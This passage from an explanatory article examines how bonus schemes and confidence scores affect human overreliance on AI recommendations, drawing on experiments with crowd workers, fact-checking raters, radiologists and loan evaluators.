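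### Paying for agreement

The bonus rewarded independence, but the experiment could not distinguish independent answers from copied ones. Participants saw the system's answer before they chose to solve the grid, and could remember it when the grid appeared. Under the flat bonus, entering the same answer by hand raised the pay for a right answer from 3p to 6p. Some participants said they did this on purpose.

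The copying rate of 45.4% includes honest agreement, since someone who recognised a dog on their own and answered "dog" counts as a copier if the system also said "dog". The rate would have risen somewhat even if nobody had cheated, because people solved more images. The ten images on which the system was usually better are more informative, because the system was right on all of them and so every accepted answer was correct. Subtracting the accepted answers from all correct answers suggests that baseline participants were right on about 30% of the images they solved themselves, compared with about three-quarters in both bonus groups. So most of the extra "solved" answers were ones that participants would otherwise have accepted with one click, and the employer would have paid a bonus to get them.

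The flat bonus was also too generous by the researchers' own formula. They assumed that solving an image took 20 seconds and set the bonus so that solving every image would earn as much as accepting every answer. The flat-bonus group solved most of its images and still completed 27 in five minutes, so each solved image took at most about 14 seconds on average. At that speed, the formula gives a bonus of about 1p instead of 3p.

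If the employer paid a bonus only for correct answers that differ from the recommendation, reviewers would earn nothing by copying it. With 16 categories, disagreeing without examining the case would seldom earn the bonus either, but with two, the scheme would need the charge for wrongful overrides described earlier. Alternatively, the employer could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has answered, though any blind first judgment takes extra time.

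### Confidence scores

A targeted bonus depends on knowing where the software is likely to be wrong. Confidence scores are *calibrated* when they match the software's accuracy, so that it is right on 40% of the cases given 40% confidence. Holstein and colleagues calibrated theirs by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, which they chose using images they had set aside.

Suppose a lender's software reports 80% confidence on applications from a new region but is right on only 45% of them, while a reviewer working alone would be right on 70%. The scheme would not offer her the bonus on these cases, where she could help most. She would also have less reason to check them than under ordinary accuracy pay, because the scheme funds the bonus by cutting the basic reward. If that reward falls from 6p to 3p and her effort is worth 1p, she solves a case herself only if she expects to be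 at least 33 percentage points more accurate than the software, instead of 17. If the software's confidence scores are too low instead, the employer pays her to redo work that was already right.

Calibrated confidence scores are not enough for choosing which cases get the bonus. Software that is right on 98% of cases and reports 98% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which cases are more likely to be wrong. The employer also needs to know how well people do on the cases that get the bonus.

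Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI's confidence scores to find cases where people were more accurate than the AI. The AI checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy, and its confidence was the share of up to 50 attempts that gave the same verdict. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = .012). The raters did not see the AI's verdict, so they could not copy it. An employer whose scores are good enough to target a bonus can also withhold the AI's recommendation on low-confidence cases.

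### Paying more for right answers

The effort-cost rule also predicts that larger rewards or penalties for the final answer will reduce overreliance, because they shrink λ/(γ + β). Such accuracy pay becomes expensive when errors are rare, but the systems in these experiments were often wrong.

Some results agree with the prediction. In another experiment from the maze paper, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, although seeing both rates in one session may have made the difference more striking. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) concludes that giving participants a potential bonus and deducting part of it for each wrong answer improved their decisions with AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for the AI's advice less often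 and gave more correct answers when money was at stake.

Other experiments found little or no benefit. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they were right on at least 80% of their sentences. On sentences where the AI was unsure, unaided raters scored 67.3% without the offer and 68.9% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The offer seemed to help unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% with it, 61.4% without, p = .049). But even when both groups could earn the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, per-item payment and feedback changed people's general performance on reasoning puzzles, but faulty AI answers still lowered their accuracy.

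The form of the payment may explain part of the disagreement. Typical raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment were right about 70% of the time, so many were unlikely to reach 80%. Beck and colleagues, whose bonus also had no consistent effect, paid 75p only to the most accurate 10%, an average of 7.5p per participant.

Difficulty probably matters too. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. More effort can solve a maze but can't supply missing knowledge. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and others that found performance pay improves quality only on tasks where effort makes a difference.

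### Professionals

Most of this evidence comes from online workers doing short tasks for small sums. Professionals also care about promotion, reputation and their clients, and some rely on software too little.

A bonus for working alone could make the radiologists described earlier perform worse, because it would reward them for setting aside AI predictions they already give too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists also treat such predictions as independent of what they have seen themselves, although the two sources overlap. The effort-cost rule doesn't account for radiologists who underweight the predictions, since it predicts too much reliance.

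Loan evaluators in a real-world study did better by overriding the algorithm selectively. A researcher said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. A flat bonus for independent work would pay for every loan, including those where the evaluator only confirms the algorithm's answer.
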